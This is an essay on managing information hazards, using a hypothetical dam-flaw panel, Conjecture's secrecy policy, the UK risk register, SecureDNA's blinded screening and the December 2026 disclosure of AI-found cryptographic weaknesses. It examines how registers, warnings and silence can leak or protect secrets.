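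The post calls people who keep such secrets "infohoarders" and compares them to black holes that grow larger and more hazardous as they take in more. The comparison has some merit, because a panel known for discretion will receive more secrets, as intended.

A commenter replied that the black hole comparison contradicts the saying about two people, because a group can't keep hoarding secrets if shared secrets always get out. The commenter offered a different argument for disclosure. People who discover a hazard can't judge alone whether anyone could defend against it, and the authorities able to defend against it may not share their values. A discoverer can tell nobody, tell everybody or follow a responsible disclosure process, and the commenter thought the last option usually looked best.

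The contradiction disappears if secrets leak slowly. With five members and the 2% yearly risk assumed earlier, a panel would go about ten years on average before its first leak. If it received two serious findings a year, it would have about 20 by then. A collection can grow for years and then leak, which is worse than growing without leaking or leaking while it is still small.

Telling everybody about the dams would not strengthen them, so the post's claim that universal knowledge makes a thing safe is weaker. But its black hole comparison suggests a useful rule, that entries should be removed from a register as well as added. Once the last dam is safe, the panel should publish the finding or destroy the details, so that nobody can steal them later.

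### Who may read what

Conjecture, a start-up working on AI alignment, published its internal policy for keeping secrets. The company worried that its safety research might reveal ways to make AI systems more capable, and that other developers would use them. It calculated how quickly the chance of keeping secrets falls as a group grows. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each, it is 21%, and at 90%, it is 4%.

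The policy sorts information into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | How it moves to a more open level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as the whole company | Everyone on the project agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open, and nobody can take it back |

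A coordinator has access to every secret and private project and settles doubtful cases. The policy names three successors in order, so the company would not lose track of its secrets if the coordinator left. To add a reader to a secret project, a member asks the project leader and then tells everyone already on the list. Any of them can object, and the coordinator can veto a new reader even if nobody else objects.

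Each project has a document that lists who knows the secret and which facts they may share more widely. People who leave a project move to a separate part of the list, because they still know the secret. Conjecture admits that the document is a minor security hazard. A hazard panel's document would be a larger one, because the specialities of the people listed would hint at the subject, as they do with signed decisions.

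Conjecture usually classifies whole projects instead of single facts, because one secret is easier to keep track of than a hundred. This makes some harmless facts secret too. The same approach would suit the dams. A panel member can easily follow the rule "say nothing about case 14", but will eventually make a mistake if they have to remember that the drawings are public, the design is sensitive and the calculation is secret.

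Under the policy, the company fires deliberate leakers, even senior ones, but promises to be lenient about honest mistakes and wants to hear of them quickly. It also expects secrecy to be emotionally hard on people, and considers those who are stressed or isolated more likely to reveal secrets. One of its possible remedies is to avoid giving anyone only secret work. A panel could do the same by recruiting people who keep their ordinary jobs.

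Conjecture wrote these rules to prevent accidents, not to stop spies, and left its security measures to other documents. The coordinator is the obvious weakness in a hazard register, because a thief or a government could get everything through that one person. The panel could give its coordinator only the case numbers, the review dates and the names of people allowed to read each report. Each full report would stay with the few people who decided that case, and the coordinator would know whom to ask. Duplicates would be harder to spot, since nobody would have read all the reports.

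### One list in two editions

The UK government keeps a classified list of the most serious risks to the country, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes an edition of it as the National Risk Register. The *National Risk Register 2026*, released on July 14, 2026, contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

A public entry can be specific about consequences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new scenario in the 2026 edition in which an attacker takes over a water company's control systems. Recovery could take several months, and up to 200 people might die. Hospitals can use that description to plan for a loss of water without attackers learning from it how to get in.

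The government has published a register since 2008, but the 2023 edition was the first to match the structure and content of the classified assessment, according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*. That edition left out highly sensitive information in only a small number of cases, for reasons of national security or commercial confidentiality.

A House of Lords committee had pressed for more openness in its 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It found that the 2019 assessment covered about 130 risks at two levels of classification, Secret and the lower Official-Sensitive. The committee read the Official-Sensitive version and concluded that much of it should have been public. It also heard that secrecy kept out some of the people whose job was to find mistakes. The Natural Hazards Partnership, a group of public bodies, reviewed parts of the assessment, but its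 chair said some of its agencies lacked the clearance to see the more classified material.

The committee also complained that emergency planners struggled to get information they needed. The government did send paper copies of the Official-Sensitive version to local resilience forums, in which emergency services, councils and health bodies plan for disasters. England alone has 38 of these forums. Even if each had a 99% chance of keeping the document secret, the chance that all 38 did would be 68%. A version that so many people need can't safely contain the engineer's calculation.

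Publishing a list doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. The committee noted that the government had projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease, far fewer than Covid-19 caused. That figure was in the public 2017 register. The government now has panels from industry, charities and universities review the risks. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the Covid-19 inquiry called for a more adversarial approach, with regular "red teams" of outside experts to challenge the civil service's planning.

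The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also published pages marked Official-Sensitive that explain how the government chooses its entries. The assessment deliberately omits many risks and uses representative scenarios in their place, so the classified list might contain a general dam failure but nothing about the engineer's flaw. As this publication shows, a public inquiry can open a government's files years later, including papers whose writers expected them to stay confidential.

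Two editions of the list would work well for the dams. Everyone knows dams can collapse, so the public edition could describe a flood, its likely death toll and the warning time, and the restricted edition could add the flaw. The panel would have to keep the public likelihood score unchanged, because a sudden rise would suggest that the panel had learned something. It should also number the entries in each edition separately, since a jump from entry 13 to entry 15 would show that it had removed one.

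This design is less useful when the category itself is the secret. In a passage about war and global instability, where readers would expect secrets anyway, the UK guide says that "some highly sensitive areas are not published or individually listed". If a panel wrote the same sentence under a heading nobody had seen before, the heading would reveal the idea hazard.

### A public ledger of hidden entries

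Anthropic uses its AI models to find flaws in open-source software. Its public dashboard has an entry for each flaw that the company has reported or plans to report, with a hash commitment in place of the details. More information appears as a case progresses.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers | The hash and the commitment date |
| After it sends them the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
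| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project and the type of bug |
| If Anthropic withdraws the entry | The hash and the commitment date, marked as withdrawn |

Withdrawn entries need to stay visible in the ledger, so that outsiders can count them and ask why they were withdrawn, even though they can't read them. Otherwise the keeper could hide wrong guesses, like the earlier fraudster with 500 predictions, or delete a report that it had promised to pass on and then neglected.

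On November 2, 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, and knew of patches for 629 of those findings, about one in eight. The remaining 2,262 entries were presumably either waiting or withdrawn. The company's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws for outside security firms to check, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. This suggests that progress was slow because there were too few people to check and repair flaws.

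Outsiders can learn all this without reading any hidden entries, and a hazard panel's critics would want the same figures. For example, a panel's donors should know if it has accepted 12 findings and acted on only one.

The dates are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic takes each commitment date from its own records, and warns that the date can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. A reader who wants independent evidence of when a hash existed needs an old copy of the page. A panel could avoid this problem by publishing each hash on the day it is computed, somewhere that a third party records the date.

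New entries are also more conspicuous in a short ledger. Nobody would notice one more line among 7,349, but a panel that adds a fourth entry to a list of three reveals that it has learned of a new danger, and the severity column would show how serious it is. The panel could instead drop that column and publish a hash every day, usually of random text, as suggested earlier for its decisions. After ten years the ledger would have about 3,650 entries, and outsiders could not tell which ones recorded real risks. They also could not count the backlog, so an auditor would have to report how much of the work the panel had done. The panel could still prove later what it had known and when.

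### A list that answers without being read

Neither of these designs helps someone who needs to check a particular item against the secret list. Companies that make DNA have this problem whenever they screen an order. If every company kept a readable list of dangerous sequences on its computers, the list would soon leak. Customers also don't want to send their orders to an outside body, because a sequence may be a trade secret.

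SecureDNA, the screening project mentioned earlier, launched a system in late 2022 that lets a company ask about an order without revealing it or seeing the list. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. The company disguises, or blinds, its question, and separate key servers then process it with a secret key. The company removes the disguise to get a code, which it can look up in a database of coded hazards.

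An example with small numbers shows why this works. As in the earlier zero-knowledge proof example, everyone replaces each number with its remainder after dividing it, this time by 23. The secret key is 3.

1. The company turns the ordered sequence into a number by hashing it. Suppose the number is 4.
2. It picks a random blinding exponent, 5, and works out 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024, which becomes 12. It sends the 12 to the key servers.
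3. The key servers raise 12 to the power of the key. 12<sup>3</sup> = 1,728, which becomes 3, and they send this back. (It equals the key only by coincidence.)
4. The company removes the blinding by raising 3 to the power of 9. 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683, which becomes 18.
5. It sends the 18 to the database, which checks whether 18 is among its codes.

The exponent 9 cancels the exponent 5 because 5 × 9 is 45, and raising any number to the 45th power gives the same number back when only remainders after division by 23 count. The company is left with 4 raised to the power of the key, 3, without learning the key. The result is 4<sup>3</sup> = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. SecureDNA made the database by raising the number for each hazard to the power of the same key, so if the sequence behind the number 4 is on the list, its code is also 18 and the company gets a match.

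The key servers can't recover the order from the 12, because other orders could have produced it. If the company had started with 2 and picked 10 as its exponent, it would also have sent 12.

No single server needs to hold the whole key. Suppose one server has a share of 1 and another a share of 2. The first returns 12<sup>1</sup> = 12, and the second returns 12<sup>2</sup> = 144, which becomes 6. The company multiplies the answers and gets 72, which becomes 3, the same as before. The real system uses enormous numbers and a more flexible way of sharing the key, invented by Adi Shamir. It works even if some servers are offline, as long as a chosen number of them respond.

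| Who | What they see in the example | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| The curator who compiles the list | 4 | Every hazard on the list |
| The DNA company | 4, 12, 3 and 18 | Its own customer's order, and whether it matches |
| Each key server | 12 | That someone has asked about something |
| The database | 18 | Whether that code is on the list |

Splitting the key protects the list against theft. A thief who steals SecureDNA's coded database can't test guesses without the key, and would have to break into several key servers to get it. Ordinary hashes of short descriptions wouldn't give this protection, because a thief could guess the descriptions as quickly as in the earlier example. If SecureDNA discovers a break-in, it plans to change the key and recode the database. The curator's readable list remains a target, so a panel that copied this design should keep that list on a computer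 with no network connection.

Sherman and colleagues examined the system built around the cryptography, but did not review the cryptography itself in detail. They found that the servers could not reliably verify the identity of the company they were communicating with. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed this weakness.

The auditors also disagreed with SecureDNA's team about how much the list's secrecy matters. The team considered secrecy a fairly minor goal, important mainly for the few newly discovered hazards, because public documents already describe most known ones. The auditors considered it important and pointed out that a much simpler system would be enough if it were not. A panel's register would consist almost entirely of new discoveries, so the auditors' stricter standard is the right one for it.

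SecureDNA also gives approved laboratories tokens that let them order particular listed sequences. The holder can pass on permission for some of those sequences but can't add any. A panel could issue permissions to read its reports in the same way. Version 1.1.0 can also give a company a signed record of each answer, as proof that it screened the order. If a panel did the same, an engineer with a signed and dated "not listed" answer could show that her finding was new if the panel later refused to pay, claiming it already knew.

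### Guessing what is on the list

Nobody can read the coded list, but anyone allowed to query it can guess an item and see whether it matches. How much they can learn this way depends on the number of possible items. The shortest sequences that SecureDNA checks have 30 letters. DNA has four letters, so there are 4<sup>30</sup> possibilities, or about a billion billion. The name of a risk is far easier to guess. The earlier example had 2,000 dam designs and 100 parts that might fail, which makes 200,000 combinations.

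| What the guesser has to find | Possibilities | Time at 1 million guesses a day | Time at 1,000 a day | Time at 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dam design | 2,000 | 3 minutes | 2 days | 200 days |
| The design and the part | 200,000 | 5 hours | 200 days | 55 years |
| A random 30-letter DNA sequence | 10<sup>18</sup> | 3 billion years | 3 trillion years | 300 trillion years |

These are the times needed to try everything. A real guesser would start with the likeliest answers and might finish much sooner.

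Longer descriptions would be harder to guess, but they would also make the list less useful, because the method finds only exact matches. DNA has a standard spelling, but two engineers could describe the same flaw in different words and get unrelated codes. To recognise duplicates, the panel would have to make everyone choose from fixed menus for details such as the type of structure, the design and the part. Shorter menus would catch more duplicates, but an attacker would also need fewer guesses.

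SecureDNA limits guessing partly by having its key servers and database each count the sequences a company has asked about in the previous 24 hours and compare the total with that company's limit. For a hazard register, a limit of 10 queries a day would move a guesser from the left of the table to the right.

A daily limit on guesses doesn't work without identity checks, because someone with 100 false accounts could make 1,000 guesses a day. SecureDNA therefore requires users to have digital certificates that trace back to the foundation that runs the system, and its servers keep a list of revoked tokens.

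Certificates also have an expiry date. If a panel's certificates lasted 90 days, a person limited to 10 guesses a day could try at most 900 of the 200,000 combinations, less than 0.5%, before someone reviewed their application again. An expiry date also cuts off people who have changed jobs and thieves who have stolen an old certificate, but it can't undo a correct guess.

SecureDNA's team told the auditors that its main defence is to watch for unusual activity and block whoever is responsible, but the auditors did not see the software for this. A panel that wanted to do the same would have to weigh monitoring against privacy, because blinding hides guessers' questions as well as honest engineers'. For example, the panel could see that someone had asked 300 questions in a month, but not that all 300 were about dams.

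If reporters can check whether a risk is on a hazard register, either answer could help an attacker. A match confirms that a suspected weakness is real and that experts consider it dangerous, while no match suggests that nobody is working on a defence. The safest rule is to let reporters submit findings but never let them query the list. The panel has to read each report anyway, so it can look for duplicates itself.

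Blinded queries would be more useful between panels. Suppose Britain and France each had a panel, and neither wanted to show the other its register. When the British panel received a report about dams, it could ask whether the French register had a matching entry. If it did, the two panels could share the cost of a specialist and avoid contacting the same owners separately. If it didn't, the French panel would learn only that the British panel had made a query. Serious reports are rare, so a limit of ten queries a year might be enough. A dishonest panel would then need 200 years to check 2,000 dam designs, although it could still ask about the ten it most suspected in the first year.

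## What silence and vague warnings reveal

Even if nobody outside the panel reads the engineer's report, outsiders may learn that old dams are a dangerous subject. They might notice that people who used to write about a certain design have stopped. Or the panel might give the public a vague warning that prompts someone to look for a flaw they had never thought worth looking for.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

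The best-known case of inferring a secret from silence involves the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause, and they announced it in an American journal. In early 1942, while stationed in Voronezh with the air force, Flyorov went to the university library to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and he saw that the leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

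American physicists had begun holding back fission papers in 1940 so that Germany could not use them. This protected the data, but the gap in the journals revealed the idea hazard, which was that a bomb might be possible. War work such as radar could have explained a general fall in physics papers, but it could not so easily explain why one subject and all its best-known authors had disappeared. Flyorov's letter was not the only reason the Soviet government started a uranium project later in 1942. Soviet spies had been reporting on the British bomb project since 1941.

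A silence reveals more when publications were frequent before it. Suppose the dam engineer publishes about one paper a year on her design, at irregular intervals. By chance, she would publish nothing in 37% of years. An observer who starts with a 1% suspicion that she has found something dangerous, and who assumes that she would then stop publishing, should raise it to only 2.7% after one silent year, but to 17% after three and 60% after five. These probabilities would be lower if the observer allowed for retirement or illness. But if all the specialists together publish ten papers a year on average, a year without any would happen by chance less than once in 20,000 years.

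The panel should therefore never ask everyone who knows the design to stop writing about it. It could ask only the engineer to avoid mentioning the flaw and to keep publishing on a related topic, such as maintenance costs. This takes up her time, and she has to choose topics that don't lead a careful reader back to the flaw.

### What it is worth to know that something exists

Searching for a flaw costs money, and most searches fail. Suppose a criminal could extort $1 million by threatening to exploit a flaw in a dam. If checking one design costs $100,000 and one design in 50 has such a flaw, finding one would take 50 checks on average and cost $5 million, so the criminal wouldn't search.

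Then the panel announces that one of ten old designs has a serious flaw. The criminal now needs 5.5 checks on average, which cost $550,000, and the search is worth it. If the panel had said "one of twenty designs", the average cost would have been $1.05 million and the criminal would probably not have searched. A vague warning is safer when the danger could be in many places.

If AI agents cut the cost of a check to $10,000, finding a flaw would cost $500,000 on average even without an announcement. At that price the criminal would search anyway, so the panel's silence would protect the dams less.

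### The encryption warning of December 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had findings about cryptography that were too dangerous to publish in full but important enough that some disclosure was needed. Rumours began before any warning, and a different finding set them off. Anthropic had privately shared some papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Researchers discussed the work at a closed MIT meeting in November, and a cryptic post by an Anthropic employee then fed rumours that the company had broken encryption, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

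According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on November 25 that the AI companies were almost certainly sitting on "bombshells", and readers took this as a hint of something specific. On November 29 Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he knew about Anthropic's paper from a briefing, posted a hash of its title. He had not added a random number to the title before hashing it, and by 7:10 the next morning someone had recovered the title. Anthropic published the papers that evening. The new attack needs a quantum computer, and it beats existing methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

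The warning about the other discovery came two days later, on December 2, when the NSA told the operators of the US government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In that notice, the NSA called the threat "significant". The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes both the notice and the joint statement.

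The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. Kobie's *Confused by warnings?* (2026) says in its summary line that the government saw no immediate threat "but its own NSA disagrees". Both notices could be true. The NSA was writing to people whose messages have to stay secret for decades, and it warned them that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. Most of the public has no such secrets, but the agencies left readers to work out this difference.

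Eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call late that night. One of them was Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic. In a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that the company had received a briefing, that it was "a big deal", and that he couldn't give all the details yet. He told people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, an older method, was affected. Prince later backed off and advised people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, called "not very clear".

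By December 3 bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low (Constantin, 2026, *Prince*). Shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

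Many people also mixed up the two discoveries. CyberScoop's first story on the NSA notice, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), connected the notice with the lattice papers. A reader could easily have concluded that the post-quantum standards were in trouble, which was close to the opposite of what the NSA wanted people to think.

### The statement of December 5

On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the findings were theirs. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They added that the lattice papers were unrelated. They said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates, and they did not name an algorithm.

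The White House circulated the statement together with one from the Director of National Intelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes this as an attempt to avoid repeating the week's confusion, and quotes a US official assuring people they did not need to hoard food. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) blamed the lack of details for an "information vacuum" that online speculation filled. Some people feared that RSA was completely broken, and others that banks had only days or weeks left. The Saturday statement addressed some of these fears, but Johnson noted that nobody had said whether the discovery weakened the affected standards or cracked them.

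### How outsiders worked out the algorithm

By the time the companies declined to name an algorithm, cryptographers had a good idea which one it was. The NSA could keep quiet about what was weak, but it had to tell operators what to use. It told them to turn on post-quantum methods where they could, and otherwise to choose the strongest options from a 2015 list.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published on the day of the notice, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) compared these instructions with the agency's standing advice. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which popular browsers and messaging apps use, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, but that RSA and a larger curve might still work as a stopgap.

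On December 3 Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common curve of that size. They did this to protect their users, but the announcement also hinted at where the weakness was. On December 7 the *New York Times* reported that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography, according to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*.

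| What the companies withheld on December 5 | What outsiders had by December 8 |
|---|---|
| The algorithm | A "weaker version" of elliptic curve cryptography, according to the newspaper's sources |
| The exact discovery dates | Anthropic knew by October, and OpenAI reproduced the result in November |
| The methods | Nothing public |

The dates also came out through the press. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a Reuters report that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October and that Google's had stopped in November. Someone who knew only when Anthropic's work paused could have made a reasonable guess at when the company found something.

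When officials explain little, people also guess at their motives. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspected that the NSA had known of the weakness for a decade and was admitting it only because AI models could now find it. The main clue was that the agency had left P-256 off its approved list in 2015, which it would also have done if it only wanted a wider margin of safety.

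### Whether they chose well

The companies' case for secrecy is strongest for the methods. As with Google's hidden circuits, most defenders had no use for the methods, and the replacement already existed. Valsorda found the notice frustrating to interpret but thought its message was clear, urgent and important for people who could infer what it left unsaid.

That was also the problem with it, because most people responsible for computer systems are not cryptographers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, criticised the communications on the first evening. The privacy researcher Chris Soghoian titled a post "Silence at NIST, Panic on X"; NIST is the US agency that publishes the standards in question.

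Withholding the algorithm's name seems to have achieved little. Naming it officially would have removed any doubt about where to search, whereas Valsorda's inference might have been wrong. But anyone capable of developing an attack could also read Valsorda, and the name was in a newspaper five days later. Meanwhile, less expert defenders couldn't tell which of their systems to replace first. If the agencies weren't willing to name the algorithm, they would have done better to issue one notice instead of two and to say on the first day that the lattice papers were a separate matter, since neither step would have given an attacker useful information.

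Agreeing on one notice means more people have to know about the finding before anyone warns the public, and it may delay the warning.

### Arguing about secrecy in public

On December 6 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering restrictions on AI research into cryptography. Constantin (2026) writes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that researchers might need security clearances and the agency might get a first look at findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such work. The NSA replied on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026) and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies.

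This argument itself creates an attention hazard, as the attempt to ban *Spycatcher* did. A foreign intelligence service that had paid little attention to AI codebreaking could learn from a few days of headlines that the NSA might want to control it and that three leading companies had reportedly stopped. The service could decide to increase funding for the subject on that basis, without knowing anything about elliptic curves.

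The restrictions might not achieve much. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American companies are not the only ones doing such research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Officials could have avoided the headlines by imposing the restrictions secretly, but then nobody outside could have challenged them. It is less damaging to debate the rules before anyone has found anything. The engineer's panel could publish its policy on asking researchers to pause, and take criticism of it, in a year when it has no serious reports. People would still disagree about the policy, but their arguments would not draw attention to a particular discovery.

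### Citing what is already public

The biologist Kevin Esvelt thinks people should be careful even with hazards that anyone can look up. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) discusses a team that built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured pieces of DNA. The virus did no harm. Specialists already knew this was possible, because others had assembled much larger genomes. But most people would not have connected that work with dangerous viruses until news articles about horsepox explained the connection in detail.

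Esvelt then describes some public sources of dangerous information but deliberately cites none of them, and tells readers so. Each citation seems almost harmless to the person who adds it, but together they gather scattered facts into a convenient guide. Esvelt calls this a tragedy of the commons. The author who cites a source gets the whole benefit of a better-supported argument, while everyone shares the added danger.

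Esvelt's argument applies best to attackers who are less determined or less skilled, because a tidy list saves them weeks of sorting good sources from bad. It applies less to determined attackers, who may be able to find public material without help. Leaving out citations also means that readers can't check the claim and have to trust the author. The journal's reviewers could check the sources privately, which would restore some of that trust.

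Esvelt did cite the horsepox paper itself, using it to argue for better screening of DNA orders. That seems a reasonable exception, since the paper was already famous and readers could do something about the problem. The dam panel could apply the same test to its public documents. It doesn't need to mention the archive that holds the old drawings, even though the archive's catalogue is open to anyone.

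### Refusing to confirm or deny

The usual way to keep silence from revealing information is to give the same answer to every question, whatever the truth is. American officials call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A panel with this policy would answer every question with "we neither confirm nor deny that we have received any report", starting in its first week, before it had received any.

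A policy of refusing to comment quickly fails if the panel makes exceptions. Suppose the panel covers 20 fields, is keeping a risk secret in only one of them, dams, and denies false rumours. A journalist who asks about each field in turn will get 19 denials and one "no comment", for dams. Asking about groups of fields ("is it any of these ten?") would identify dams in no more than five questions.

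False rumours can tempt a company to make exceptions to a policy of silence. On December 4, 2026, the former drug executive Martin Shkreli mischievously claimed that someone had a proof that ordinary computers could efficiently do anything quantum computers can. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Mark Chen flatly denied it. The denial was useful in a week when people were nervous, but it gave them a reason to wonder about any rumour that OpenAI didn't address.

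A refusal attracts less notice if people are used to it. When the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause their research, the non-answer became the summary line of DiMolfetta's (2026) story, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

The policy prevents the panel from calming people. If a false story spreads that a dam is about to collapse, the panel has to let residents panic or let someone else, such as the dam's inspectors, reassure them. The policy also gives a dishonest panel an excuse never to explain itself, so the panel would still need the outside auditor who checks its payments.

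### Keeping harmless things secret too

Withholding a dangerous finding reveals less about it if a panel also withholds harmless ones. If the panel withholds only dangerous findings, an outsider who learns that a finding was withheld can tell that it is dangerous. If the panel also withholds 19 harmless findings for every dangerous one, the outsider should think there is a 5% chance that the finding is dangerous.

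The same method can hide a pause. Suppose AI companies routinely held every cryptography result for six months before publishing. If one of them then stopped work because of a dangerous discovery, it would still have half a year of finished papers to release, and readers would notice nothing in the meantime. (The companies would also have to keep their staff from talking about the pause, which the labs did not manage in 2026.)

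This has serious drawbacks. Nineteen sets of people wait for results they could safely have used, and nobody outside can correct mistakes in them, as happened with the supposed new botulinum toxin. People who regularly handle secrets may also become careless if they know most of the secrets are trivial. The physicists of 1940 could have filled the gap in the journals by continuing to publish harmless fission papers. But someone would have had to decide which papers were harmless, and Germany would have benefited from any mistake.

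A fixed delay is the better choice for a hazard panel because it has fewer drawbacks than permanent secrecy. The panel could publish all its harmless work a year late and announce the delay in advance.

### Saying what is safe

In their December 5 statement, the companies said they had not broken the post-quantum standards. This was the most useful sentence in the statement, because those already moving to the standards knew they could carry on. Without it, some organisations might have waited because of the lattice papers.

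Reassurance also helps attackers by letting them rule out possibilities. Suppose an observer thinks a weakness is equally likely to be in RSA, small elliptic curves, large elliptic curves or lattices. Ruling out lattices leaves three candidates. If officials then say that RSA and large curves are adequate for now, only small curves remain. Valsorda reasoned roughly this way.

Officials could have cleared only the replacement and said nothing about the older methods. That would have left three candidates, but operators who couldn't switch for a year would not have known what to use until then. Prince's advice to distrust both RSA and elliptic curves similarly revealed less about the real weakness than the NSA's guidance did, but caused more alarm and more work, some of it on systems that may have been fine.

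The dam panel should declare unaffected only the options that people need to switch to, and as few others as possible. It could tell governments that dams built to current standards are not affected, which would help anyone planning a new dam while revealing almost nothing about which old design is. If it cleared 19 of 20 old designs to reassure people living near those dams, it would reveal that the twentieth is affected.

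### Warning people who can act

A warning does the most good when its readers can act on it. The operators of US government networks could, because they already had instructions for moving to post-quantum cryptography. New national security systems had to use it from January 1, 2027. Otto reported that earlier in 2026 the president had also moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. For these readers, the warning changed the order of work they already had to do.

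Other people who heard the same warning could do much less about it. Bank customers could only wait for their bank, and bitcoin holders could sell. The head of Britain's cyber security agency seems to have had this in mind when he urged organisations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

The NSA could have written to its operators privately, but so many people run those networks that the letter would soon have become public. Or it could have demanded faster work and cited only quantum computers, a reason it had been giving for years. That would have revealed nothing new, but it would have been less persuasive, because people tend to put off acting on a warning they have heard many times. The agency would also have lost trust when the real reason came out.

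The dam panel has a similar choice. Until owners can start repairs or towns can practise evacuating, a public warning would frighten residents and prompt attackers to search for the weakness, with no benefit. But waiting denies residents who might have moved away the chance to do so. Once there is something towns can do, the panel could promote the general defences discussed earlier through an ordinary review of flood safety. It should expect residents to be angry if they later learn that it knew more than it said.
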